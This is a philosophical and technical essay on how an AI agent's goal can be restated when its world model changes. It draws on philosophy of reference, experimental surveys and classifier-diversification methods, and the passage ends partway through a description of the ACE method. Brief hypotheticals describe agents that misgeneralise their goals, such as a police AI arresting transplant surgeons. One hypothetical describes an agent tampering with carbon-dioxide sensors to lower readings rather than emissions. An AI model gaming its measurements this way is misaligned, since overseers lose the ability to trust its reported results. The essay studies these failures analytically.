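# Human verdicts as a test of goals transferred to unfamiliar world models

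## Why transferring a goal to a new world model has no answer key

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent adopts a new model of the world in which its goal, stated in the terms of the old model, has no definite meaning. Peter de Blanc named the problem in a 2011 paper on artificial agents, but people run into it too. Someone who comes to believe that everything consists of atoms may wonder what "person" or "pain" now means. The goal then has to be restated in the new model's terms, and usually nobody knows what the correct restatement is. One way to test a proposed restatement is to set some cases aside, ask people whether the restated goal treats each case rightly, and score it by how often they say it does.

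### Goals live inside models

A world model, or ontology, is the set of things, properties and states an agent uses to represent the world. Engineers tend to define it by what it does. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of work on robots and similar systems, defines a world model as anything that uses the history so far, and perhaps a candidate sequence of actions, to predict how the task-relevant parts of the environment may change. *World Models* (2026) adds that the representation is compact. A compact model leaves out most of the world, and a goal can refer only to what the model includes.

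The simplest way to state a goal is to give each state of the model a number, with higher numbers for better states. Decision theorists call this a utility function and write it U: O₀ → ℝ, where O₀ is the set of states in the model. U assigns no value to anything outside O₀. *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the problem this causes using the example of a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. The robot's model contains everyday objects with shapes and colours, and its utility function takes a list of these objects as input. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The utility function now receives particles, which it has no rule for evaluating, and the program crashes.

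An agent can't avoid the problem by always keeping its old model. *Ontology identification*, an article on the same site, describes a hypothetical agent that must make as much diamond as possible, where diamond is defined as carbon atoms each bound to four others. The agent can only consider worlds made of indivisible atoms, as in the physics of around 1900. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest explanation available to it is that an enormous computer made of these atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its camera. It then tries to maximise diamond in the imaginary world that contains the computer.

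Defining the goal over the agent's inputs, which stay the same when the model changes, doesn't help much either. De Blanc (2011) rejects this approach in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* because the people who build an agent care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) instead proposes that the designer write specifications that will match the right objects in whatever model the agent learns. That seems a sensible way to build such an agent, but somebody still has to judge whether the specifications matched the right objects.

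### De Blanc's search for a map

De Blanc supposes that a programmer has defined a utility function U over the states of an agent's old model, O₀, and that the agent now considers a new model, O₁, more accurate. He looks for a function φ that maps states of O₁ back to states of O₀. To value a new state s, the agent translates it into an old state and looks up the old value: U′(s) = U(φ(s)). A correspondence is a mapping like φ from the states or concepts of one world model to those of another, and a transferred goal is a restated goal like U′. De Blanc lets φ be uncertain, so one new state may map to several old ones with different probabilities. Its value is then the average of their values, weighted by those probabilities.

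Many functions would do this, so he needs a way to rank them. He wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states, and to come as close as possible to an exact structural match. To measure closeness, he adds a second function from O₀ to O₁ and tests how well each model simulates the other. He translates a state of the new model into the old one, uses the old model to predict the result of an action, translates that result back, and compares it with the new model's direct prediction. He then does the same in the opposite direction, and also compares the two models' predictions about the agent's sensors. He adds up the discrepancies using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another), and a computer search adjusts both functions to make the total small.

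De Blanc's test case is a corridor. In the agent's old model, the corridor has four cells, and the agent's goal is to stand in the one at the right end. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, the search matched the new end cells with the old ones, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old middle cells, at 0.503 and 0.496. The transferred goal gives 1 to the right-hand cell and 0 to the rest, which de Blanc says "agrees with our intuitions".

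That remark is the paper's only check on whether the transferred goal is right. The quantity that the search minimises measures only how well each model can stand in for the other. The corridor is also an easy case, since the agent can see when it has reached the end. If the goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, the same φ would give that cell a value of 1 and the middle cell a value of 0.503. Nothing in either model determines whether standing in the middle is about half as good. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models, and he ends by suggesting that someone study how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

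### Counting people in a room full of atoms

A goal about people shows the difficulty better than one about a corridor. An agent runs a building and must keep the number of people in a certain room at ten or fewer. Its old model represents the world as solid objects, some of type "person", and the goal applies to the count of those in the room. Its new model represents the world as atoms and has no "person" type.

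An obvious restatement is to count every collection of atoms that would pass for a person. This fails at once. At the surface of a body there are countless atoms that one could include or leave out, each choice gives a slightly different collection, and each collection would pass for a person. On this rule a room with one occupant holds many millions. Philosophers know the puzzle as the problem of the many, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* (2003) surveys the attempts to solve it. Two of them translate readily into counting rules for the agent:

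- The near-identity rule, after David Lewis, treats collections as one person when they have almost all their atoms in common.
- The no-overlap rule, after Dan López de Sa, looks for the largest number of person-like collections of which no two share an atom.

Both rules give zero for an empty room, one for a room with one adult, and three for three adults round a table. The agent could run the building for years on either rule without anyone noticing which one it had. The rules disagree when conjoined twins who share an organ come in. The near-identity rule gives two, because the twins' bodies fall far short of sharing almost all their atoms. The no-overlap rule gives one, because every collection of atoms that would pass for either twin includes the shared organ, so any two such collections overlap.

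Nearly everyone would say that two people have come in, but no measurement could have settled this, because the rules don't predict where any atom will go. An agent could therefore have a perfect physical model of the room and still get the count wrong.

### What an answer key would have to be

Testing is routine when the correct correspondence is on record. Computer scientists who match one database vocabulary to another, and who also call these vocabularies ontologies, have held a yearly contest since the 2000s, the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative. *Experiences from the anatomy track in the ontology alignment evaluation initiative* (2017) describes one of its oldest tasks, which is to match 2,744 terms for mouse anatomy with 3,304 for human anatomy. The organisers have a reference list of 1,516 correspondences. They compute a system's precision (the share of its proposals that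 are on the list) and its recall (the share of the list that it found), then combine the two into a single F-measure. The best system in the OAEI (2025) results scored 0.941.

Even in this field, the answer key consists largely of human judgments collected beforehand. For the reference list, software proposed matches and subject experts accepted or rejected them, which yielded 830 correspondences. Further comparison, and some reworking of the vocabularies themselves, produced the rest. The organisers corrected the list in 2008, 2010 and 2011, and researchers have since pointed to errors that remain. *Crowd-OM* (2026) notes that reference lists in the contest have gone out of date, since newer systems find plausible matches that the lists lack, and proposes asking a crowd to judge those matches. No list existed for vocabularies in defence and security, so Dilworth, Cotovio and colleagues (2026),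 in *Improving Interoperability among Defence and National Security Ontologies*, made one by pooling the output of several matching systems and checking the result by hand. They call it a silver standard, which is appropriate because systems that work alike can share a mistake, and a match they all miss never reaches the person who checks.

A transferred goal is harder to check against a correct answer. The new model may be one the agent learned and no expert has read. Anyone who already had the correct correspondence between the old and new models could use it to write the new goal, and would not need a transfer method or a test of one.

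The models themselves can sometimes supply part of the key. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) study two agents whose models make identical predictions about what both can observe but explain it with different internal concepts. They ask when one agent can be sure that its concept is a function of the other agent's concepts, whatever those are. Given two things that both agents observe, the concept must account for everything the two have in common, so that they are independent once its value is known, and either one alone must be enough to determine that value. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, because any chunk of the gas reveals it, and once it is known, the details of one chunk give no information about those of another. Wentworth and Lorell prove that, without further constraints, only a concept that meets both conditions is guaranteed to be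 a function of the other agent's concepts, and some distributions contain no such concept. It is doubtful that "person" qualifies in a case like that of the twins.

There is a further reason why the key is missing, and I think it goes deeper than ignorance of the new model.

*Ontology identification* compares two questions: whether an atom of carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than the common kind, counts as carbon for an agent that wants diamonds, and whether a chimpanzee counts as a person. Someone can know every relevant fact about the neutrons or the chimpanzee's brain and still not have settled the question. When a new model divides something that the old one treated as a single unit, it exposes borderline cases that never arose under the old goal. Anyone who restates the goal in the new model's terms also decides how to treat those cases, intentionally or not, and that decision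 is partly about what to value.

The people whose goal it was may be able to judge whether it transferred correctly. Almost all of them can count the people in a room, though few could write down a rule for counting persons in terms of atoms. According to *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, people who learn physics keep treating persons as basic things and use physics when they need it, rather than rebuilding their everyday model on top of it. If so, they still have a working concept of a person and can apply it to a new case if it is described in terms they understand. *Ontology identification* also calls asking the programmers the obvious recourse, but warns that an agent that has just lost its concept of a person may be unable to locate them. People can avoid that difficulty by running the test themselves before the agent acts.

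### From verdicts to a score

A rater is a person who judges whether a goal, or the concept it uses, applies to a given case. Each such judgment is a verdict. The test has six steps.

1. Decide what the verdicts stand for. "Two people" might report how raters use a word, express what they care about, or be evidence of a fact that they could get wrong. In the discussion under *Implications of automated ontology identification*, one participant doubts that any safety guarantee is possible unless a concept such as diamond has a true boundary. Another replies that the boundary need not cover everything, and that a diamond taken apart molecule by molecule and put together again can stay undecided.
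2. Choose the cases. A thousand ordinary rooms would not separate the near-identity rule from the no-overlap rule, and one pair of twins does.
3. Describe them. No rater can read a list of atomic positions, so somebody must turn it into words or pictures without giving away an answer.
4. Collect verdicts from several raters and combine them, which takes some rule for cases where they disagree.
5. Score the transferred goal, most simply by the share of cases in which it agrees with the combined verdict.
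6. Interpret the score, above all for the cases that no rater saw.

Asking people for verdicts is not enough to test a transferred goal, because a designer can choose a rule to fit the verdicts. After hearing the verdict on the twins, a designer can replace the no-overlap rule with the near-identity rule and report full agreement on every case so far, but the new rule was chosen because it agrees on the twins. A held-out case is one that the tester reserves for testing the transferred goal and whose verdict played no part in producing it. Suppose the held-out case is a man with an artificial leg. The collection of atoms that includes the leg would pass for a person, and so would the collection without it. Because the two differ by a whole leg, the near-identity rule counts two people, where any rater would count one. (Lewis has the same problem with a house and its attached garage.) The no-overlap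 rule, which failed on the twins, correctly counts one person here.

Machine learning also relies on holding evidence back. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* summarizes the method as splitting the data in two, allowing anything on the training part, and ranking models on the test part. Philosophers of science have long disputed whether holding evidence back makes it count for more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to William Whewell and John Stuart Mill in the 1840s. Ronald Giere argued that facts used in building a hypothesis cannot support it, since they had no chance of refuting it. Colin Howson gave a counterexample in which someone draws many tickets from an urn, notes the share of black ones, and proposes that the urn contains about that share. The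 draws produced this hypothesis, and they also support it very well.

Howson's example is sound, but it depends on a trusted account of how the draws work, which leaves only one number to estimate. A goal restated over atoms can have any number of clauses. Its designer can add one for twins, another for artificial legs, and so on until the rule matches every verdict on a list, and the rule can still be useless on the next case. Patrick Maher's thought experiment is closer to this situation. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another predicts all hundred in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust only the second person's prediction of the last toss, because predicting 99 tosses correctly is evidence of a reliable method. Similarly, agreement on held-out cases is evidence that a method of transferring goals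 is reliable.

Test results become weaker evidence as the test is reused. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) warn in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that an analyst who repeatedly checks the same held-out set and adjusts each new attempt to the results can easily overfit to that set too. The mouse and human anatomy contest kept its reference list secret from 2007 to 2010, but the list has been public since 2011, so the makers of a high-scoring system may now have seen the answers. With human verdicts, the remedy is to collect new ones on new cases, and each round takes raters' time.

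## What a human verdict is taken to show

Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a town's reservoir full of water. Its old model has one type of liquid, "water", the clear, drinkable stuff that falls as rain. Its new model has molecules instead, and the designer has restated the goal so that only H₂O counts. One held-out case is a lake of a liquid that isn't H₂O but looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst just as well. Most raters say it is water, but the transferred goal doesn't count it. Whether the designer should change the goal depends on what the raters' answer shows, and philosophers have defended at least four views about that.

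### Evidence about what "water" refers to

In the 1970s Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that its lakes and rivers contain a liquid with a long chemical formula, which he shortened to XYZ. Putnam concluded that XYZ isn't water, and that it wasn't water in 1750 either, when nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart.

Putnam was arguing against the theory that a word refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. XYZ fits the everyday description of water, so if it isn't water, something other than the description must determine what "water" refers to. Putnam and Saul Kripke proposed instead that people attach a word to samples and pass it on to others, and that the word then covers whatever is of the same kind as the samples. Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, call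 this the causal-historical theory and recount Kripke's example of the tiger. If an optical illusion made tigers look four-legged and striped when they had three legs and no stripes, the usual description would be false of them, but "tiger" would still refer to them. People who use a word competently can therefore be wrong about what it covers.

On this view, a verdict is fallible evidence of a fact, like a witness's report. A mismatch means that either the goal or the verdict is wrong, and the designer has to find out which. In the lake example, one chemist's analysis could outweigh the verdicts of a thousand raters, and the designer could leave the goal as it is.

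All this assumes that ordinary words line up with scientific kinds. According to *Water is not H2O*, this assumption lets philosophers treat what an everyday word covers as an empirical question. There is some evidence against it. In a 1994 study by the psychologist Barbara Malt, which Tobia, Newman and Knobe recount in *Water is and is not H2O*, people judged tea to be 91% H₂O and salt water only 83%, though presumably salt water is water and tea isn't. *From naturalness to materiality* adds that many scientific kinds have no structural essence, and that scientists classify partly according to their aims.

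Putnam allowed for something like this, as Martí points out in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms*. If the samples of water had turned out to share only superficial properties, anything with enough of those properties would have been water. But then XYZ would be water too. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that Putnam can't give up essences and still keep his conclusion about Twin Earth. "Person" looks even harder than "water". Chemists found a structure that samples of water share, but it is difficult to imagine what a scientist could find in a sample of people that would decide between the two rules for counting conjoined twins.

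### Verdicts that make the answer correct

Some concepts don't refer to anything hidden that science could discover. Whether a joke is funny depends on whether it amuses people, and an audience that laughs hasn't missed some hidden fact about the joke. Philosophers call a concept response-dependent when its application depends on how suitable people respond in suitable conditions. Colour is the standard example. On one account, to be red is to look red to people with normal sight in daylight. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on how AI systems may come to represent the world, gives the related example of a chess pawn. A player who calls a piece of wood a pawn is adopting rules for how to treat it, and any other piece of wood would have worked as well.

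Suppose people's verdicts determine what counts as "water". If people would drink XYZ, swim in it and put out fires with it, and would still call it water after hearing about its chemistry, then they can't be wrong that it is water. Any mismatch between the goal and their verdicts is then an error in the goal, and the designer of the reservoir agent must add XYZ to what the agent counts. The argument is stronger for "person", since a goal about people exists only because somebody cares about people.

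The theory runs into trouble because verdicts vary with things that shouldn't matter. If raters say on Monday that the lake is water, and deny it on Tuesday after reading a different introduction, the theory implies that the lake turned into something else overnight. Defenders answer that only verdicts given under suitable conditions count. Crispin Wright, who did much to develop the theory, required them to specify these conditions in substance, because "whatever conditions produce the right answer" would make the theory empty. But each added condition, such as requiring raters to be attentive or to understand the chemistry, disqualifies some of the verdicts that a tester can collect.

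### Verdicts as decisions

Perhaps the question had no answer before anyone asked it. In his 1945 paper "Verifiability", Friedrich Waismann argued that most everyday concepts have an "open texture", meaning that the people who use them have not settled, and could not settle in advance, how they apply in every situation. He asked what we would say about a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation, or about a cat that grew to a gigantic size. Open texture differs from vagueness because a stricter rule could fix how many grains make a heap, but no rule could anticipate every surprise. A case is indeterminate when the old concept does not settle it, however much anyone knows about the case.

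The history of jade is a real example. Chinese craftsmen had carved nephrite for thousands of years when jadeite, a similar-looking but different mineral, began to arrive from Burma in quantity in the eighteenth century. According to Joseph LaPorte's *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004), the Chinese knew that the stone was new to them and came to call it jade anyway. Jadeite stood to nephrite roughly as XYZ stands to water, so if the word covered only stones with the same structure as the old samples, they were all mistaken. LaPorte thinks they weren't, because their earlier use of the word had left the question open. They could also have refused to call jadeite jade without misusing the word. He makes a similar case about heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron. Chemists count it as water, but he argues that the word's use before the 1930s didn't require them to.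 In his view, speakers often make such choices and afterwards describe them as discoveries.

An old concept can also have more than one successor. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong, who works on ways for AI systems to extend human concepts to new situations, told Filan that temperature has two. Physicists turned "hot" into a relation between energy and entropy, while neuroscientists study how hot something feels. An agent with the old goal of keeping a room warm could use either concept to interpret that goal.

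If verdicts are decisions, a mismatch means that the designer and the raters have decided differently about XYZ. Neither is wrong, and more chemistry won't settle the disagreement. Whoever has the right to decide should settle it, which for a town's reservoir is presumably the town. Praising a transfer method for getting a held-out case right also becomes odd. The verdict didn't exist until the raters gave it, so a method that agrees with them has predicted their choice rather than discovered a fact.

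Treating verdicts as decisions would, if taken too far, excuse almost any answer. Someone who counted the conjoined twins as one person would seem to be making a mistake, not just a different decision. Jadeite's toughness and colour were reasons to call it jade, and no one proposed calling coal jade. Past usage can settle many questions even when it leaves one open. A tester who treats verdicts as decisions therefore has to say which held-out cases are open, and people may disagree about that too.

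### What people would say if they knew more

Martí often asks students of the philosophy of language whether pigs would fly if we called birds "pigs". About 80% say yes. She then explains that the question is about the animals we now call pigs, in a world where people use the word differently, and the students soon see that those animals wouldn't fly. Martí doubts that people's first reactions are good evidence of what they think, and she doesn't conclude that the students ever believed those animals would fly.

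If she is right, the standard might be the verdicts people would give if they had the relevant facts and time to reflect. Peter Railton similarly argued in 1986 that what is good for someone is, roughly, what a fully informed version of that person would want them to want. Armstrong mentions a similar option for AI systems, idealising human feedback in ways that people would themselves accept as an idealisation. This approach is attractive because it keeps human judgment as the standard while allowing that any particular rater can be wrong.

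A mismatch is then inconclusive until the tester knows whether the raters would stand by their verdicts. Raters who called XYZ water may have been thinking about drinking it, and might change their minds if they learned that the reservoir supplies a chemistry laboratory.

Nobody can collect these verdicts. A tester can teach raters some facts before they judge, but somebody has to choose the facts and their order, and two honest ways of teaching them could leave the same person with different opinions. If both count as making the person better informed, there may be no single verdict that the person would give if better informed. Armstrong concedes part of this when he calls idealised feedback "itself a form of extrapolation". A designer who used such feedback to check an extrapolation would therefore be relying on a second one.

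### Which view fits people's actual answers

These views lead to different expectations about how people will answer. People should say XYZ isn't water once they learn its formula if they treat hidden structure as decisive, but say it is if they go by appearance and use. Hesitation, or an even split, would be easier to explain if the question is open.

Early results were already mixed. In 1996 Braisby, Franks and Hampton tested cases modelled on Putnam's, using familiar words such as "cat". According to Devitt and Porter, only 58% of the responses in one experiment and 76% in another agreed with the causal-historical theory. Many participants also contradicted themselves by giving the same answer, true or false, to the statements that Tibby is a cat although not a mammal and that Tibby is not a cat but a robot controlled from Mars.

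Tobia and colleagues suspected that people hold both opinions about Twin Earth at once. They recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Each participant read about a liquid, a metal or an animal that lacked the inner constitution of water, gold or tigers. Some read that it looked and behaved just like the familiar thing, and others read that it didn't. All participants then chose between three statements. The statements about the liquid were that it is water, that it isn't, and that it is water in one sense but, on reflection about what it really means to be water, is in another sense "not truly water at all". When the liquid, metal or animal looked and behaved like the familiar thing, the answers were as follows.

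| Sample resembles | In one sense yes, in another no | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Tiger | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |

Only a quarter of participants gave Putnam's answer, that a liquid that looks like water but has a different structure isn't water. When the liquid also looked different from water, 81% said it wasn't water.

The two-sided statement may have been popular partly because it let people avoid choosing. In a second experiment, 182 participants rated its two halves separately on a scale from 1 to 7. For samples that looked right, the averages were 4.73 for the positive half and 4.39 for the negative half, neither far above the midpoint of 4. Tobia and colleagues suggest also asking people whether a man of five foot eleven is tall in one sense and not tall in another. If people agree to that too, the popularity of the two-sided statement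 is weaker evidence that "water" has two senses. The wording also seems to matter a good deal. In an earlier experiment, Jylkkä, Railo and Haukioja (2009) offered the plainer option "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no", and Devitt and Porter report that only 17% chose it.

Participants' answers also depended on the purpose of the question. Another 456 participants judged the Twin Earth samples in one of three settings: a university rule about materials for science tests, a town rule about, for example, filling home pools, or no setting at all. They were more willing to accept the sample as the real thing under the town rule than under the university rule. Tobia and colleagues found the same pattern with a less exotic case, genetically modified salmon. Participants were more willing to call the fish salmon at a farmers' market than in a science laboratory. This held for 150 people online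 and for 193 graduate students, most of them at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford or Yale, so careless reading alone is unlikely to explain it.

Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon also argue in *Ambiguous Reference* that a term like "water" can refer through its causal history or through a description, depending on the conversation. In their experiments, participants read about the catoblepas, a beast with scales on its back and a head like a bull's, and learned that the old descriptions of it probably came from encounters with wildebeests. They tended to agree that catoblepas are wildebeests, but also to deny that catoblepas exist, although wildebeests do. Participants who had first read about early scientists with many false beliefs about triceratops were less inclined to say that the catoblepas was unreal.

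Devitt and Porter rewrote this story to make clear that medieval biologists had seen real wildebeests and misdescribed them. They hoped that a better test would vindicate the causal-historical theory, but it didn't. Martí reports that participants shown both a causal and a descriptive statement split almost evenly between them, while most of those shown only one statement accepted it, whichever it was. Devitt and Porter infer that some kind terms work causally, some descriptively and some in both ways. They also blame the tests, including their own, because people aren't competent with a word they have just met and the stories are fantastical. Someone testing transferred goals can use familiar words, but strange stories are harder to avoid because ordinary cases don't distinguish between rival restatements of a goal.

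Other researchers doubt that these words have two meanings. In *Reports from Twin Earth*, Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä (2019) ran three experiments and found that appearance and underlying nature both count, by degrees. The more a new sample resembled the standard ones, the more readily people put it in the same category. Two of these researchers later worked on *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (Haukioja, Toorman and colleagues, 2023), whose results were closer to Putnam's view. That study used three types of question to test 600 participants on samples that were superficially identical to a familiar kind but differed in deep structure. The answers did not fit the idea of two meanings, and were consistent with underlying essence as the only criterion.

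The answers also depend on who the raters are. Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025), in *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, compared Italian chemists with laypeople and found that the chemists partly build H₂O into their concept of water. They also describe a ten-country study by Machery and colleagues that included a liquid just like XYZ. Indian and Indonesian participants were less likely than Americans to classify it by its chemical structure, and people with more education were more likely to do so.

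This evidence does not justify picking one of the four views. Cohnitz and Haukioja note in *Variation in Natural Kind Concepts* that it is far from clear which kinds of variation in usage would matter. Two people may mean the same thing by "water" but disagree about whether a lake contains it because they have different beliefs about chemistry. Even unanimous answers would show only how people apply the word, and we would need a further argument to get from that to what the agent ought to do.

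The effect of purpose is probably the most useful finding for someone designing a test. A goal usually has a purpose, but the question "Is it water?" doesn't state one. If raters learn that the town drinks from the reservoir, they have a reason to judge the liquid by whether people can drink it, which may reduce their disagreement. It also seems wise to let raters answer that the liquid is water only in a sense, or that there is no answer, because a forced yes or no doesn't distinguish a confident judgment from a guess.

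### Could an AI extend "human being" better than people can?

Armstrong hopes to avoid having to define "human being". He would point to all the people now alive, tell an AI that these are humans, and have it extend the concept to situations nobody has encountered. He calls this concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept or goal learned in one setting to settings where the features that used to identify it no longer occur together. He suggests this would succeed as long as the AI could extrapolate better than we could.

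That condition creates a problem for testing the result by asking people. If the AI can do better than people, it will sometimes be right where they are wrong, so their verdicts can't be the final standard. If they were, the AI could at best agree with them. Suppose each of 100 yes-or-no cases has a correct answer, and raters get 90 of them right. An AI that gets 98 right can agree with the raters on at most 92 cases, while one that copies the raters agrees with them on all 100 but gets only 90 right. Scoring by agreement would rank the less accurate AI higher.

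Much therefore depends on what "better" means. If "human being" refers to a biological kind, an AI could be better than us at recognising humans, as a chemist is better than a layperson at recognising water. Evidence other than verdicts could confirm this, just as genetic tests can show that a bone is human. But Armstrong wants the concept for goals about human flourishing, and he told Filan that there is no "true essence of human value" to reach. One of his own examples supports this. If Neanderthals had survived in large numbers, he says, the concept of human rights would be more complicated, since they might not value everything that we do. People could draw the boundary widely enough to include them, but it is hard to see what an AI could detect, in their genes or anywhere else, that would show that boundary to be correct.

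If people's verdicts determine the correct answer, an AI can't improve on it. It could still usefully predict what a large group will say, more accurately than any one member could and across millions of cases. If verdicts are decisions, an AI could tell the people who have to choose what the consequences of each option would be, but if it settled the status of Neanderthals by itself, it would be taking a decision that belonged to them.

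Armstrong's hope is strongest if the standard is what people would say after learning more. An AI might know what we would say before we do. One of his favourite examples is the claim that all men are created equal, which led by "a relatively straight line" to votes for women, although the people who wrote it intended nothing of the kind. A tester in 1776 who scored votes for women against the verdicts of the day would have recorded a failure. The example is persuasive because we know what happened later. An extrapolation that later generations would have found monstrous could have received the same low score in 1776, and the tester could not have distinguished the two from the verdicts alone.

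Armstrong calls "ask the human" a stopgap for current systems. He thinks the harder task is to generate a set of candidate extrapolations that includes the right one. This suggests that an AI could be much better than people at coming up with ways to extend "human being" while people still decide which to adopt, just as someone who could never have found a proof may be able to follow it. This claim is weaker than the original, because the AI is no longer supposed to be better at judging the extensions. It also holds only where people can recognise a good extension when they see one. A designer who insisted that an AI was right about what counts as human, even though well-informed people still disagreed with it, would need evidence other than human verdicts, and it is hard to say what that would be for a concept like this one.

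## Tests in which people choose between candidate extensions of a goal

Several research groups have built the kind of software Armstrong has in mind, which generates different ways of extending a concept so that people can pick one. They work mostly with image and text classifiers rather than agents, and the concepts are simple, such as "smiling" or "waterbird". Their experiments show how hard it is to produce a good set of candidates, and the results can be used to estimate how many verdicts are needed to choose among them.

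### When a concept's usual signs come apart

Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping. A person whose heart had stopped also became permanently unresponsive, and their brain began to decay, so it hardly mattered which of these signs the definition used. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, imagine a police AI that still uses the old definition and arrests heart transplant surgeons because it counts each stopped heart as a death. Surgery had made it possible for a heart to stop without the other signs following, and the usual definition moved to the brain, though it will have to change again if doctors ever learn to rebuild brains.

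Franklin and colleagues use the term "model splintering" for what happens when conditions change so much that definitions that used to work no longer do. They think it can happen to any concept outside mathematics, because such concepts refer to collections of features that usually occur together. Their remedy is concept extrapolation, which should keep as much of the old meaning as possible. Goals can splinter too. Suppose an agent has to lower the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, as measured by a network of sensors. Once it can tamper with the sensors, lowering the readings and lowering the carbon dioxide become different goals, and its past training fits both.

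An ontological crisis is an extreme case of the same kind of change. Armstrong told Filan that these changes lie on a continuum, from a car painted a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to changes of ontology, where it can be quite unclear what to do. The experiments in this section are much closer to the painted car. The classifiers receive the same kind of input before and after the change, and only the combinations of features are new. No concept disappears from the model, whereas "person" did when the agent running the building switched to a model based on atoms.

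### Generating candidates and choosing one

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) explains the procedure with photos of cows and camels. Suppose every cow in the labelled photos stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that goes by the animal and one that goes by the background would both label every photo correctly. Holding back some of the labelled photos as a test wouldn't tell them apart, because they agree on those too. But they would label a photo of a cow in a desert differently, so a person's verdict on that one photo is enough to choose between them.

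Each of these classifiers is a candidate extension, one of several ways to continue a concept or goal that all fit the cases seen so far. The near-identity and no-overlap rules for counting people were also candidate extensions, and the conjoined twins separated them as the cow in the desert separates the classifiers. Philosophers had already worked out those rules, but here the software has to find the candidates, and ordinary training tends to find only the one that uses the simplest feature.

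Training several classifiers from different random starting points doesn't solve this, since they tend to settle on the same feature. Lee and colleagues showed this with Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They removed every labelled image in which a waterbird was on land or a landbird was on water. They then trained two classifiers in the ordinary way and used some extra labels to pick the better one. It was right only 36.0% of the time on its worst combination of bird and background, where guessing would give 50%. Their method, DivDis, reached 82.4%.

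DivDis first trains several classifiers together on the labelled images and a second, unlabelled collection in which some birds are on the "wrong" background. Training pushes all the classifiers to fit the labelled images but to give different answers on the unlabelled ones. A person then labels a few of the images on which the classifiers disagree most, and DivDis keeps the classifier that gets the most of these right. The person does not need to write down a rule or understand the rules the classifiers use.

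*Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, by Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, illustrates how easy the second stage can be. In an old and probably untrue story, a tank detector built for the Pentagon had only learned to recognise the weather. Leask and colleagues recreated this by training a classifier on photos of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days, and it learned to detect brightness. Their software then produced a second classifier and displayed the two images on which it differed most from the first. Anyone who knew that the aim was to find tanks could see which classifier to keep. But the researchers had planted the problem themselves and knew the answer in advance.

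### Three ways to favour disagreement

DivDis makes the classifiers' answers statistically independent. For each pair of classifiers, it looks at the unlabelled images and compares how often each combination of answers occurs with how often it would occur by chance. The difference is a penalty in training:

L_MI = D_KL( p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) ‖ p(ŷ₁) p(ŷ₂) )

Here ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are the two classifiers' answers, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which de Blanc also used. The penalty is the mutual information between the answers, which is zero when knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Lee and colleagues preferred independence to opposition because a classifier that always reverses another's answer uses the same feature. They also added the usual penalty for mistakes on labelled images and an optional one that discourages a classifier from giving every image the same answer.

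Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, do aim for opposition. Their method, D-BAT, trains one classifier in the ordinary way and then trains another to fit the same labels while contradicting the first on the unlabelled images. For each of these images, the penalty for agreeing is

A = −log[ p₁(0)p₂(1) + p₁(1)p₂(0) ]

where p₁(0) is the probability that classifier 1 gives to class 0, and so on. The expression in brackets is the probability that the two answers differ. If both classifiers give 90% to the same class, that probability is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If they give 90% to opposite classes, it is 0.82 and the penalty drops to 0.20. The second classifier can't simply reverse the first, because it would then get the labelled images wrong.

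DivDis and D-BAT both depend on the mix rate, the share of new cases on which the candidate extensions disagree. Suppose 10% of the unlabelled photos show a cow on sand or a camel on grass. The animal classifier and the background classifier agree on the other 90%, so their answers are neither independent nor opposed. Both methods therefore penalise this pair, although it is the pair we want them to find.

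Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, work out the mix rate that each method assumes when there are two candidates. They ask when the intended pair would receive the lowest possible penalty. Under D-BAT, this happens only if the candidates disagree on every unlabelled image, a mix rate of 100%. Under DivDis, the mix rate has to be the one that independent answers would produce:

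r* = q₁(0)q₂(1) + q₁(1)q₂(0)

where q₁(0) is the share of images that candidate 1 puts in class 0. If both candidates divide the images evenly between the classes, r* is 50%.

Their own method, ACE (short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), looks for disagreement on only some of the images. The user chooses a lower bound for the mix rate. With a bound of 10% and 1,000 unlabelled photos, ACE repeats three steps:

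1. For each photo, calculate the probability that classifier 1 answers 0 and classifier 2 answers 1, and the probability of the reverse.
2. Select the 50 photos with the highest probability of the first pattern and the 50 with the highest probability of the reverse. This is the "top-k" selection, with k = 50.
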